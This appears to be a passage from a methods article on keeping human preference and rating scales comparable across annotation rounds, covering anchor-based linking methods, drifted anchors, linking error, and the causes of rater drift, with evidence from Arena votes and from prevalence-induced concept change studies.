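| Anchor 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Anchor 2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Anchor 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Anchor 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
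| New answer | – | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The anchors average zero in both rounds, but their spread in round 2 is half their spread in round 1, so $A$ is 2 and $B$ is 0. The new answer moves from 0.6 on the round 2 scale to 1.2 on the round 1 scale. A constant shift would have left it at 0.6, below the fourth anchor, although raters in round 2 preferred it to that anchor 55% of the time.

Strengths have no natural zero, so the software might instead have set the first anchor to 0 in round 2. The anchors would then be at 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the new answer at 1.1. The stretch would still be 2, but $B$ would be −1, and the new answer would again end up at 1.2.

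*Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales* (2021) explains that a Bradley–Terry model can place two objects on one scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them. So raters in round 2 must compare the new answer with at least one anchor, or with something they compared with an anchor.

The halved strengths could mean that the raters in round 2 were twice as noisy, or that they cared half as much about the differences between the answers, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. If the raters were noisier, 1.2 is a good estimate of how the raters in round 1 would have judged the new answer, and those raters would have preferred it to the fourth anchor 60% of the time. If people's preferences have weakened, 55% is the right figure for today's users. The order of the answers is the same either way, so the cause matters less to a team that only ranks models than to one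 that reports how often people prefer them. Anchors with an agreed key can help distinguish the two causes.

Estimation error pulls the stretch towards 1. If each strength in the example had a standard error of 0.3, the anchors' apparent standard deviations would be about 0.74 and 0.45, instead of the true 0.68 and 0.34. The stretch would then be near 1.6, and the new answer near 1.0.

### Ten translations under four screen layouts

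The choice of scale also affects the stretch, as data on translation ratings show. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to score ten Japanese translations of the same English material from 0 to 100, nine by machines and one by a human. The interface showed one, two, three or four translations at a time and was otherwise the same.

The average score was 72.9 with one translation on the screen and 79.7 with two. A project that switched from one to two between rounds could mistake this seven-point gain for better translations. The system that scored highest with one translation on the screen gained 5.0 points and the one that scored lowest gained 10.7, so a constant shift fits badly. It misses the ten systems' original averages by 1.4 points on average, compared with 0.8 for the mean/sigma method, which stretches the scores by a factor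 of 1.32.

However, the stretch falls to 1.07 if we treat each average as a percentage and convert it to log-odds. Most of the original stretch came from the top of the scale, where good translations had less room to rise. A constant shift of about 0.38 in log-odds would work nearly as well. This conversion is worth trying before concluding that raters have become noisier.

A link that only shifts or stretches the scale cannot change the order of the items. The human translation ranked fifth with one translation on the screen and third with three. Some of this difference may be chance, but if it is real, such a link cannot correct for it.

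WMT, the yearly machine translation competition, adopted side-by-side scoring in 2026. WMT (2026) described human evaluation as one of that year's largest changes and named the method of Zouhar and colleagues as the source of its annotations. Annotators score against written descriptions, for example that a translation between 45 and 60 is usable only after substantial revision. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the released data contain 102,060 annotated items in 23 campaigns, with tutorials and attention checks kept separate. Zouhar and colleagues argue that simple averages of these scores are enough to rank the systems, without later correction. That may be right within one campaign, but comparing the averages with those of earlier campaigns, in which annotators scored one translation at a time, would still require a link.

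### Matching response curves

In the two-parameter model, a link changes the discriminations as well as the difficulties. Chen (2013), in *Remove or Keep*, shows why. If every ability $\theta$ becomes $A\theta + B$, every difficulty $b$ becomes $Ab + B$ and every discrimination $a$ becomes $a/A$, then

$$\frac{a}{A}\big[(A\theta + B) - (Ab + B)\big] = a(\theta - b)$$

so the model predicts exactly the same responses.

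The mean/sigma method uses only the difficulties and weights them equally, which is a problem for lopsided anchors. If 97% of raters choose one answer in spring and 99% choose it in autumn, the difficulty changes by 1.1 logits, though the share changes by only two percentage points. With 20 anchors, that change alone would move the average difficulty by 0.06 logits.

Curve-matching methods avoid this by comparing the predicted probabilities. For each anchor, the spring estimates give a curve $P_j(\theta)$, the chance of a cautious choice at every leaning. The autumn estimates give another curve, $P_j^*(\theta)$, which depends on the choice of $A$ and $B$. Haebara's method chooses the $A$ and $B$ that minimise the squared gaps between the curves, anchor by anchor:

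$$\int \sum_j \big[P_j(\theta) - P_j^*(\theta)\big]^2\, w(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where $w$ gives more weight to the leanings that are common among raters. The Stocking–Lord method adds up the anchors' curves first and then compares the totals:

$$\int \Big[\sum_j P_j(\theta) - \sum_j P_j^*(\theta)\Big]^2\, w(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Suppose that at some leaning one anchor has a probability of 0.7 in spring and 0.6 in autumn, and another has 0.4 and 0.5. Haebara's method counts both differences, while the Stocking–Lord method counts neither because the probabilities sum to 1.1 in both rounds. The Stocking–Lord method suits testing programmes where total scores matter, but it can miss anchors that have moved in opposite directions.

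Chen reports that in earlier research the Stocking–Lord method gave more stable results than methods based on means and standard deviations when the data were hard to fit. But curve matching needs decent estimates of the discriminations, and 100 raters may be too few for that. A team that uses the Rasch model, where every curve has the same shape, needs only the shift $B$.

### Fixing the anchors' values

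A team can also skip the conversion by holding the anchors at their spring values while it estimates everything else in the autumn data. The new items are then on the spring scale.

Schools do this when teachers judge pupils' writing by comparing scripts in pairs. No More Marking, which provides software for these comparisons, lets a school import the scores of scripts from an earlier session as fixed values. If a script scored 4.12 in the first session, it keeps that score in the second, and the other scores adjust around it. One anchor has some effect, but several are needed to put the sessions on the same scale. In the organisation's experience, links are very stable when one script in five is an anchor. After linking, the second session's average is no longer zero, and a lower average means its scripts were worse.

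The organisation suggests checking that the anchors' scores equal the imported values. This confirms that the import worked, but it can't show whether the teachers judged the anchors as before, because the scores are fixed. To test that, a team should also estimate the second session without fixing the anchors and compare the resulting anchor scores with the imported values.

Fixing the anchors at their round 1 values is unsafe if raters have become noisier. In the Bradley–Terry example, suppose raters in round 2 compare the new answer equally often with each of the four anchors. With the anchors fixed, the new answer gets a strength of about 0.65 instead of 1.2, so it ranks below the fourth anchor even though raters preferred it to that anchor.

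### Language models on a human scale

Fixed values also make it possible to compare raters of different kinds. In Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, the raters were language models, which rated social media comments for hatefulness with ten survey questions. Human annotators had already used the same questions on 50,070 comments. Their ratings supplied a hatefulness score $\theta_n$ for each comment and a difficulty $\delta_i$ for each question, in a Rasch model with an additional term for the rater:

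$$\ln\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds of rater $j$ choosing option $k$ over the next less hateful option, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold between the two. A higher $\alpha_j$ means the rater is more reluctant to call a comment hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment and question parameters at the values estimated from human annotations, and estimated only $\tau_k$ and $\alpha_j$ for the models. They used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations.

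All nine models were less reluctant than the median human to flag comments. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more reluctant, with a correlation of 0.52. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly more reluctant, lowering their odds of choosing the next more hateful option by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

A single shift per model would not make the models' ratings equivalent to human ones. Tests of whether each model was unusually reluctant on particular questions were significant for 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. The models were readier than their average to label a comment as hate speech overall, but generally more reluctant to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. A project that replaces human raters with a model between rounds should therefore expect a different shift for each question.

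Sachdeva and Boudol also estimated a scale from the models' ratings alone and linked the human scale to it through one question, about the comment's sentiment. The easier questions were spaced similarly on the two scales, but the models placed dehumanisation, violence and genocide much further apart than the human raters did. Using a different anchor question would shift one whole scale against the other without changing the spacing, so a single anchor is a poor basis for deciding which raters are stricter.

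### Estimating all rounds together

In concurrent calibration, the analyst pools the data from all rounds and fits one model, in which each anchor has a single value throughout. The Bradley–Terry model can include a noise level $\sigma_r$ for each round:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sigma_r}$$

With $\sigma$ set to 1 in the first round, the earlier example gives $\sigma = 2$ for the second round and a strength of 1.2 for the new answer. Without a separate $\sigma$ for the second round, the model would treat both rounds as equally noisy and compress the differences.

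England's National Reference Test, a yearly check on the English and mathematics of 16-year-olds, has used concurrent calibration since 2018. Most of the test's questions have stayed the same since 2017, according to *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), a study from the exams regulator Ofqual. More than 6,000 pupils take each subject every year. The questions are grouped into blocks, and each block appears in two of the eight booklets, which connects the booklets. Analysts look for questions that have drifted or leaked, and can exclude them from the link.

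Pooling makes the most of the data, but each new round slightly revises the earlier results. A team that has already published its spring scores may prefer to keep them fixed. Research on accuracy is divided. Chen cites one simulation in which concurrent calibration was generally more accurate than separate estimates, and another in which separate estimates did better with few common items.

| Method | What it allows to change | When it is safe |
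|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Strictness | The anchors are equally spread out in both rounds |
| Mean/sigma | Strictness and spread | The anchors' scores are precise and few are lopsided |
| Curve matching | Strictness and spread | There are enough raters to estimate each anchor's curve |
| Fixed anchor values | The raters' average leaning | The anchors have not moved and raters are as consistent as before |
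| All rounds together | The average leaning, and noise if the model includes it | The anchors have not moved and earlier scores may change |

### Linking without anchors

Teams that forgot to repeat items can sometimes link the rounds afterwards. *Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales* describes a method for exam papers from different years. Experts see pairs of scripts, one from each year, and say which is better. The analyst then models how the probability of preferring the newer script depends on the difference in marks, and finds the difference at which the experts are evenly divided. Each script needs only one comparison, while a reliable Bradley–Terry scale needs 10 to 14 per script.

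An annotation project could do the same with old ratings. Suppose a new group of raters compares autumn answers with spring answers, and the log-odds of preferring the autumn answer are

$$0.4 + 0.8D$$

where $D$ is the autumn answer's original rating minus the spring answer's. The raters are evenly divided when $D$ is −0.5. An autumn answer rated 3.5 is therefore as good as a spring answer rated 4.0, and the autumn raters were half a point stricter. The result reflects the new group's values, which may differ from those of the spring raters.

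Ofqual's researchers tested such methods in 17 exercises with scripts from the National Reference Test, whose difficulty they already knew from the statistical link. The results mostly agreed closely with that link. But the booklets differed in difficulty by at most about 4% of the marks in mathematics and not at all in English, so the exercises provide little evidence about larger differences.

Background information on the raters, the other substitute for anchors, has the further weakness that it misleads if it is not comparable between groups, as *Sequential generalized kernel equating* points out. For example, if a vendor rewrote its qualification test between rounds, the team would have to equate the scores on that test first.

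### Keep, drop or down-weight a drifted anchor

Dropping a drifted anchor from the link attributes its movement to the anchor itself, while keeping it attributes the movement to the raters or the instrument. Either choice can be wrong. Chen notes that removing a question whose drift reflects a real change in the trait adds error, just as keeping a faulty one does.

Chen simulated two yearly tests, each taken by 3,000 pupils, with 30 questions in common. Three of these questions drifted in some conditions and eight in others, always in the same direction. The table gives the share of pupils that each method placed in the correct one of four achievement levels when eight questions drifted by 0.4 in difficulty and the two groups were equally able.

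| Method | Harder, kept | Harder, dropped | Easier, kept | Easier, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds together | 81% | 72% | 81% | 59% |
| Fixed values | 79% | 70% | 68% | 74% |
| Stocking–Lord | 78% | 71% | 68% | 74% |

Dropping the questions clearly hurt concurrent calibration. With the other two methods, dropping them hurt when the questions had become harder and helped when they had become easier. Chen concludes that, over all the conditions, dropping or keeping the questions makes little difference for those two methods, and that keeping them is reasonable.

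The result is not very surprising. Eight of 30 questions that each move by 0.4 shift the average by only 0.11, so dropping them removes little error. In some runs, the dropped questions also stopped counting towards pupils' scores, which made the scores less precise. An annotation team would not lose precision in this way, because the target items have their own judgments.

Another simulation, Li's *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items* (2012), favours dropping drifted anchors. It used tests with mostly right-or-wrong questions and a few worth several points. Removing drifted anchors worth several points generally improved the equating, even though the remaining anchors then resembled the whole test less well. Drift in these questions probably does more damage because they carry more weight in the total.

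The decision to drop an anchor should depend more on why it drifted than on how far. *How much item drift is too much?* gives the example of an examination question about HIV, which would have tested obscure immunology in 1986 and knowledge of current events in 1992. Holding the question at its old difficulty would make the later candidates look better at immunology than they were. An annotation team should likewise drop an anchor recommending an app that has since shut down, but keep one about medicines whose ratings fell because the new instructions are harsher on health answers, since the same change affects the medical targets. If a team drops 2% of its anchors, the choice of which to drop hardly affects the link, but if it drops 60%, it may have dropped the wrong ones.

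When an anchor's drift is unexplained, down-weighting it is a compromise between keeping and dropping it. Suppose five anchors shift by −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 1.0 logits. The average shift is 0.2 with the last anchor and 0 without it. If the team instead caps each anchor's deviation from the link at 0.2, the link is 0.05, because the four stable anchors' deviations from that value sum to −0.2 and cancel the outlier's capped deviation of 0.2.

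Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, use this idea for the Duolingo English Test, whose questions change constantly. Each quarter has tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of candidates, and refitting the whole history at every update can require more memory than is available. So they analyse each quarter separately and link it using a version of Haebara's method. Large gaps between curves count in proportion to their size, not their square, so a few drifted questions can't dominate the result. Questions with more responses get more weight. Before linking, they fit a provisional mean/sigma link, remove the tenth of the anchors furthest from it, and repeat this up to five times.

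Over four quarters, the difficulties from the shortcut correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data, and the logarithms of the discriminations correlated at 0.991. The shortcut therefore reproduces the full analysis, but a drift shared by most of the anchors would bias both. The screening suits very large banks better than small anchor sets, because five passes could remove about 40% of the anchors even if none had drifted. A project that started with 40 anchors would then have only about 24.

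### How uncertain the link is

Even when the anchors are sound on average, a different set of them would have given a slightly different link. The uncertainty this adds is called the linking error. For a constant shift, it is the standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the anchors' shifts and $n$ is the number of anchors. The same formula helps a team choose how many anchors to use. With 20 anchors and a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, the linking error is $0.3/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.067 logits.

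This error belongs in every comparison between the rounds. Suppose that after linking, the autumn target items score 0.15 logits lower than the spring ones, and the standard error from sampling raters and items is 0.05. The difference looks like three standard errors. With the linking error included, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.067^2} \approx 0.084$$

and the difference is only 1.8 standard errors. Hiring more raters would reduce the first part but not the second. Comparisons within a single round are free of linking error, because a constant shift cancels when one autumn answer is compared with another.

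A stretch adds more uncertainty for items far from the anchors. As with a regression line, the linking error for an item that lies $z$ standard deviations from the anchors' average is roughly

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1 + z^2}$$

With the same 20 anchors, the standard error of the fitted conversion rises from 0.067 at the centre to 0.15 two standard deviations away. Answers from newer and better models often score far from the centre, so it helps to include some very good answers among the anchors.

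Jewsbury and colleagues warn against treating the linking error as separate from the other errors, because the link comes from the same data as the items' scores. Their analysis of each quarter produces many plausible sets of values for all the questions, and they calculate a new link for each of 200 sets, so the results for every question include the link's uncertainty. A smaller project can get a similar result by resampling its raters and anchors, repeating the whole analysis a few hundred times and measuring how much the final comparison varies. This covers a single link between two rounds, but a project that links each round to the previous one adds a new error with each link.

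## Working out what moved the anchors

A team can test its anchors for drift and link its rounds without knowing why the anchors moved, but it needs to know the cause to decide whether the link should remove the movement. The best clues are which raters and topics show the movement, when it began, and whether it appears in ratings or in choices.

Votes on Arena, the public website for comparing AI models, provide all of these clues except the topic. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1,260,967 votes that visitors cast on 2,231 frozen pairs between May 2023 and August 2024. A visitor writes a prompt, reads two anonymous answers, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which was fast for a share that averaged 17.1%.

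Most pairs were on the site too briefly to show this trend alone. Half of the votes were on pairs that visitors judged for about two months or less, so the 15-month trend comes from many short, overlapping series. Fourteen pairs collected at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all of them, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties hardly changed. Among the votes that still picked a winner, the stronger model's share had no trend in 2024. The 95% interval for its change over those seven months was −1.9 to +1.9 points, while rejections rose by about 14 points. The steady share makes careless voting an unlikely cause in 2024. In 2023, when there were few votes and models, the stronger model's share fell by up to nine points before it levelled off.

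Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a vote with a simple rule. If the voter perceives the two answers as having quality $q_A$ and $q_B$, and accepts nothing below a threshold $r$, the vote is "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

Rejections can rise because voters raise their threshold, because they look more closely and notice more faults, or because the answers get worse for reasons unrelated to the voters.

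### Harder prompts, altered models and a new page

Even when model versions are fixed, people may ask harder questions, the company running a model may change its settings, and the website may change its design. The pool of voters also changes. The table shows how fast rejections rose when the researchers controlled for each of these changes.

| Rival explanation | Comparison | Rise per month (points) |
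|---|---|---|
| None | Same pair over time | 1.71 |
| Different prompts | With controls for language, code, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty | 1.63 |
| Different prompts | Only easy, single-message prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Altered settings | Only dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
| Altered settings | Only models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| New page design | Only within periods between 11 major edits to the page | 2.61 |
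| New page design | Only within periods between all 56 edits | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Different voters | Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The prompts are the hardest to rule out, because the data contain no prompt text, only labels for features such as language and difficulty. Controlling for all the labels and for the length of the conversation lowered the trend from 1.71 to 1.57. These controls also raised the share of the variation in votes that the model explains from 0.1% to 2.0%. If unmeasured features of the prompts lowered the trend at the same rate, they would have to explain another 21% of the variation to remove it:

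$$1.57 - 0.14 \times \frac{0.21}{0.019} \approx 0$$

That is about eleven times as much as the measured features explain, which seems unlikely.

Still, the calculation assumes that the unmeasured features work like the measured ones, and at least one may not. A frozen model's training data stops at a fixed date. As the months pass, more prompts will concern later events, and the model's answers to them will get worse even if the voters don't change. None of the labels records this. The closest available test to one with fixed prompts uses only prompts that many visitors sent. Its trend is 1.61 with a standard error of 0.96, so it could easily be zero. Anchors with fixed texts avoid the problem of outdated answers.

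A company can also change a model's hidden instructions or its limit on answer length without changing the version. The researchers could not see these settings, so they looked for changes in answer length. Length was stable for only eight of the 40 models they checked. Answers from Llama 3 70B grew by almost 6% a month, even though its weights never changed. When both models in a pair were stable, rejections rose less than in the full data, though still clearly, so such changes may explain part of the trend but probably not most of it.

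Changes to the page would show up as jumps on particular days. Around the 11 major edits, the share of "both are bad" votes jumped up or down by an average of 1.6 points. The researchers measured jumps the same way on 36 dates with no major edit nearby, and the average was also 1.6 points. An annotation team can use the same check by measuring how much judgments of the same anchors jump in an ordinary week before attributing a jump to a new instruction.

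### The same voters and the newcomers

Among the 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month, so the trend is not just a result of Arena attracting harsher visitors over time. Practice may explain part of it, since in any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters. Controlling for the number of earlier votes lowers the trend from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month, so practice on the site accounts for perhaps a fifth of it.

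Later newcomers were also harsher. Someone whose first recorded vote came in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than someone who arrived in May 2023. Practice on the site cannot explain this, since these people had no earlier recorded votes. A change in who visited the site could, but it would not explain why the same people became harsher over time.

One explanation that fits both groups is that people everywhere got used to better AI. The models on the site improved so much that an average model from August 2024 would beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Voters seem to have raised their standards about as fast as the models improved.

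The researchers identified voters by network address, so several people in a household or office may count as one voter, and a returning visitor with a new address counts as a newcomer. They could follow only 6% of voters for a month. The same pattern could also come from two causes acting together, such as practice among regulars and a changing mix of newcomers.

### Subtracting the drift on other models

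Seventeen of the 18 most-judged frozen models had a significant rise in rejections. A company that watched only its own model would have concluded that the model was getting worse. To find out how much of the rise the models shared, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated, for each model, how rejections changed from month to month on all the frozen pairs that did not include it. They subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs and measured the remaining trend.

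In this made-up example, rejections of one model's pairs rise by two points a month.

| Month | Rejections on the model's own pairs | Rise on other pairs since month 1 | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0 | 12% |
| 2 | 14% | 1.5 points | 12.5% |
| 3 | 16% | 3.5 points | 12.5% |

After the subtraction, the trend is only a quarter of a point a month. In the real data, the average trend across the 18 models fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

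This is the same subtraction that annotation teams do with anchors. Because the correction for each model comes entirely from votes on other models, the result is good evidence that frozen pairs can remove drift from items outside the anchor set. But it does not prove that the voters caused the drift, because prompts that became harder for every model would also raise rejections on all the pairs, and the subtraction would remove that increase too.

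The adjustment would also remove the effect of a real change in what people need. Someone who asked an AI for a birthday poem in 2023 may have relied on one for work by 2024, and an answer that was good enough before might not be now. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest that platforms report both the adjusted figure, which holds the standard fixed, and the raw one, which measures current satisfaction. Annotation projects could sensibly do the same.

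### A higher bar or a closer look

We also can't tell from the votes whether voters raised their threshold or scrutinized the answers more closely. Suppose the perceived qualities of two answers average 0.5 and 0 across prompts, each with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0, voters reject both answers 15% of the time. That rises to 26% if they raise the threshold to 0.3, or if they keep it at 0 but notice enough extra faults to lower both perceived qualities by 0.3.

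Whether raters are looking more closely or applying a higher threshold matters for training. Closer scrutiny makes labels more accurate because raters catch faults they had missed. With a higher threshold, raters see the same faults but tolerate fewer of them.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose using answers with known flaws to separate changes in scrutiny from changes in the threshold for accepting an answer. An annotation team could add a few answers with planted errors to each round and ask raters to mark the mistakes they find. If spring raters mark half of the errors and autumn raters mark 70%, scrutiny has increased. If both groups mark half but the autumn group rejects more of the answers, the threshold has probably risen.

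The Arena data can't show whether better AI causes the harsher votes, because the average quality of the models had a correlation of 0.99 with the calendar date. Anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well. To test for a causal effect, the researchers suggest an experiment in which people use either a strong or a weak AI on similar tasks and then judge the same saved answers.

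### When the mix of items changes

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar experiment with simpler materials. Students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and judged whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue". Students who kept seeing an even mix did not change their judgments in this way.

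The same thing happened with moral judgments. In the last of the seven studies, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really cause itching. At first a third of the proposals were unethical. For half of the students, that share then fell in steps to about 4%, and those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals.

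Warnings did little to stop the shift. In the dot studies, it occurred even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer or asked them to judge the same dot the same way throughout. Offering $10 to the most consistent students reduced it only somewhat. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer dots blue.

Annotation projects create these conditions whenever models improve. Suppose raters flag harmful answers, and a third of the target items are clearly harmful in spring but 4% are in autumn. Autumn raters may then flag borderline anchors that spring raters accepted, even though the texts and instructions haven't changed and the public may be no less tolerant. A team that knew only that the anchor ratings had moved could easily report a change in values.

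A team that wants to track how harmful the models' answers are should let the link remove this kind of drift, because raters who have become stricter with borderline anchors are probably stricter with borderline targets too. The team could also try to prevent the drift by adding harmful answers to keep the mix constant. But raising the share of harmful answers from 4% back to a third would take about 44 extra harmful answers for every 100 targets, which would be expensive, and unpleasant for the raters.

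### Why the mix matters

One explanation is range-frequency theory, in which people judge an item partly by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among all the items they have seen. Suppose an anchor has a harmfulness of 5 and raters in both rounds have seen answers from 0 to 10, so it lies halfway between the extremes. In spring half of the other answers are less harmful, and in autumn 90% are. If raters give position and rank equal weight, the anchor's score rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A rater who flags everything scoring above 0.6 would flag the anchor only in autumn.

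The theory also predicts that adding a few extreme items will weaken the effect. If the autumn batch included some answers with a harmfulness of 20, the anchor would be only a quarter of the way up the range, and its score would be about 0.58, just below the cut-off. Levari tested this idea in 2022, and Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) that widening the range of the rarer category reduced or removed the shift.

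Another possible explanation is the sequence of items. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) fits a model by Wilson to the study's own data. In the model, recent items push the next judgment in the opposite direction, so an answer seems more harmful after a run of harmless ones. People also tend to repeat their recent responses, which counteracts this effect. Devine and colleagues gave the dots and ethics tasks to 60 younger and 60 older adults. The older group shifted less in both, apparently because they repeated their earlier responses more. A change in the mix of items could therefore shift the judgments of a younger pool of raters more than those of an older one.

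Under the sequence account, Arena voters should be harsher just after seeing a very good answer. But Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the strength of the models in a voter's previous comparison had almost no effect on the next vote, and the slight effect among repeat voters was in the opposite direction. That fits a standard that builds up slowly over weeks of using AI, although they tested only the immediately preceding comparison.

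The mix of items probably affects pairwise choices less than ratings, since both answers are on the screen and raters don't have to remember a standard. It may still have some effect. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which people judged how similar colours were, without naming them. Their judgments differed depending on whether the colours were evenly split between categories or 90% from one.

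The effect isn't universal. Albrecht and Spektor note that it seems to occur when people judge the size of women's bodies but not men's. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that reruns psychology experiments, could not reproduce the result for women's bodies with 201 participants. It blames the design, which included very few of the in-between images on which judgments were most likely to shift. The original study had the same weakness but twice as many participants. An annotation team should treat a change in the mix as a plausible cause of drift, but still test it.

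### Feedback can reverse the shift

Many projects tell raters immediately whether they got a test item right, and this feedback can reverse the effect of prevalence. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online, with each person judging 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both parts, the share of dots from the blue half dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. People then called more of the in-between dots blue when they had no feedback, and fewer when they had it.

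Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their rate of "blue" responses steady when they get no feedback, and their mix of errors steady when they do. Without feedback, they can only notice that they are saying "blue" less often, so they say it more. With feedback, they notice that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms, so they say it less. A larger online study with images of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, found the same reversal, though the shift without feedback was too weak to be statistically reliable. It also found that people who had just finished a block with feedback and few targets remained reluctant to report a target in the next block.

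The mix of feedback items can change how people judge the other items. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Everyone looked for cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the unlabelled images. Some people got feedback on a set of images where 20% showed cancerous cells, and others on a set where 50% did. The people who got the 50% set missed fewer cancerous cells.

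A project could change its feedback items between rounds without thinking of them as part of the instrument. If half the spring items were harmful but only a tenth of the autumn ones were, the autumn raters might flag fewer anchors even with the same instructions. Adding raters would not help, since they would all have the same bias. In laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students who knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

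### Reading the pattern

The table lists patterns that a team might find on its anchors.

| Pattern | Likeliest reading | What it leaves open | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New raters differ, returning raters have not moved | The project recruited a different sort of people | The public may have changed while returning raters kept old habits | Compare new and returning raters of the same age, country and education |
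| Returning raters moved too | A general change in standards or in the instrument | Practice, tiredness or memory of the anchors | Look at new raters' first session, then rerun the old instructions on a split sample |
| Ratings moved, pairwise choices did not | Raters have a higher threshold or look more closely | Whether people now need better answers | Add answers with planted errors and ask raters to mark them |
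| Only one topic moved | A change in views on that topic, or an edit that mentions it | A news story, or a new mix of target items on the topic | Read the edit history, and rerun the instructions without the edit on a split sample |
| A jump when the instructions changed | The new instructions | Anything else that changed that day, such as pay or scoring | Compare with jumps on ordinary dates, then rerun the old instructions on a split sample |
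| Borderline anchors moved after the target items improved | The new mix of items | A general change in strictness | Give a random half of the raters the old mix |

A project can show several of these patterns at once. On Arena, newcomers and returning voters both became harsher, and only the absolute verdicts moved. The last pattern is the easiest to misread. Any change in strictness moves borderline anchors by more percentage points than clear-cut ones, so the timing of the movement is a better clue than its size.

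Comparing new and returning raters requires both groups to work in the same round. Suppose the made-up project brings back 50 of its spring raters in autumn and hires 50 new ones. The returning raters chose the cautious answer 60% of the time in spring and choose it 58% of the time in autumn. The new raters choose it 46% of the time. Together they average 52%, so six points of the eight-point fall come from the new raters and two from a change in the returning ones. The team should look at its recruitment before concluding that the public now favors caution less.

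When returning raters' judgments change, practice is always a possible cause. In the study of how annotators learn, Markiewicz and colleagues also compared how people worded the consequences they listed before and after several weeks of work. In 335 cases, annotators went from presenting a consequence as definite to presenting it as possible, and in 74 they did the opposite. They had become more careful about what they claimed, and a project that measured caution might have mistaken this for a change in taste.

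Tiredness and stress are harder to trace, because projects seldom record them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that strain on raters could affect the preferences that developers use for training. Its evidence comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people view disturbing material at high speed with little support. The paper acknowledges that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. This is one reason to record workload and working hours in each round.

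Anchors can also jump when a project changes how it scores its raters. In September 2022, Community Notes, where users of a social network rate notes attached to posts, introduced a rater score called Rating Impact. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that raters who had held minority views then moved towards the majority. They may have been protecting their scores without changing their minds. The study compares the periods before and after the change, so other events that autumn could have contributed. If a project starts paying raters for agreeing with one another, its anchors could move towards the majority answer for the same reason.

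### Rerunning the old instructions

The most direct way to test the effect of an instruction change is to keep some raters on the old version. In autumn, the team randomly assigns each rater to the old or new instructions, and everyone judges the same anchors. Both groups come from the same pool in the same season, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the instructions.

Suppose the results look like this.

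| Group | Cautious choices on the anchors |
|---|---|
| Spring raters, old instructions | 60% |
| Autumn raters, old instructions | 57% |
| Autumn raters, new instructions | 52% |

The new instructions account for five points of the drop. The other three come from something else that differs between spring and autumn, such as the raters, their values or the mix of target items. Splitting the sample cannot show how much each of these contributed, but if some of the spring raters returned, their answers under the old instructions would help.

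The check would need about 300 raters in each group to detect a five-point effect reliably. Raters differ so much in their leanings that with 100 autumn raters, 50 in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 4.3 points. A five-point effect would then be barely distinguishable from chance.

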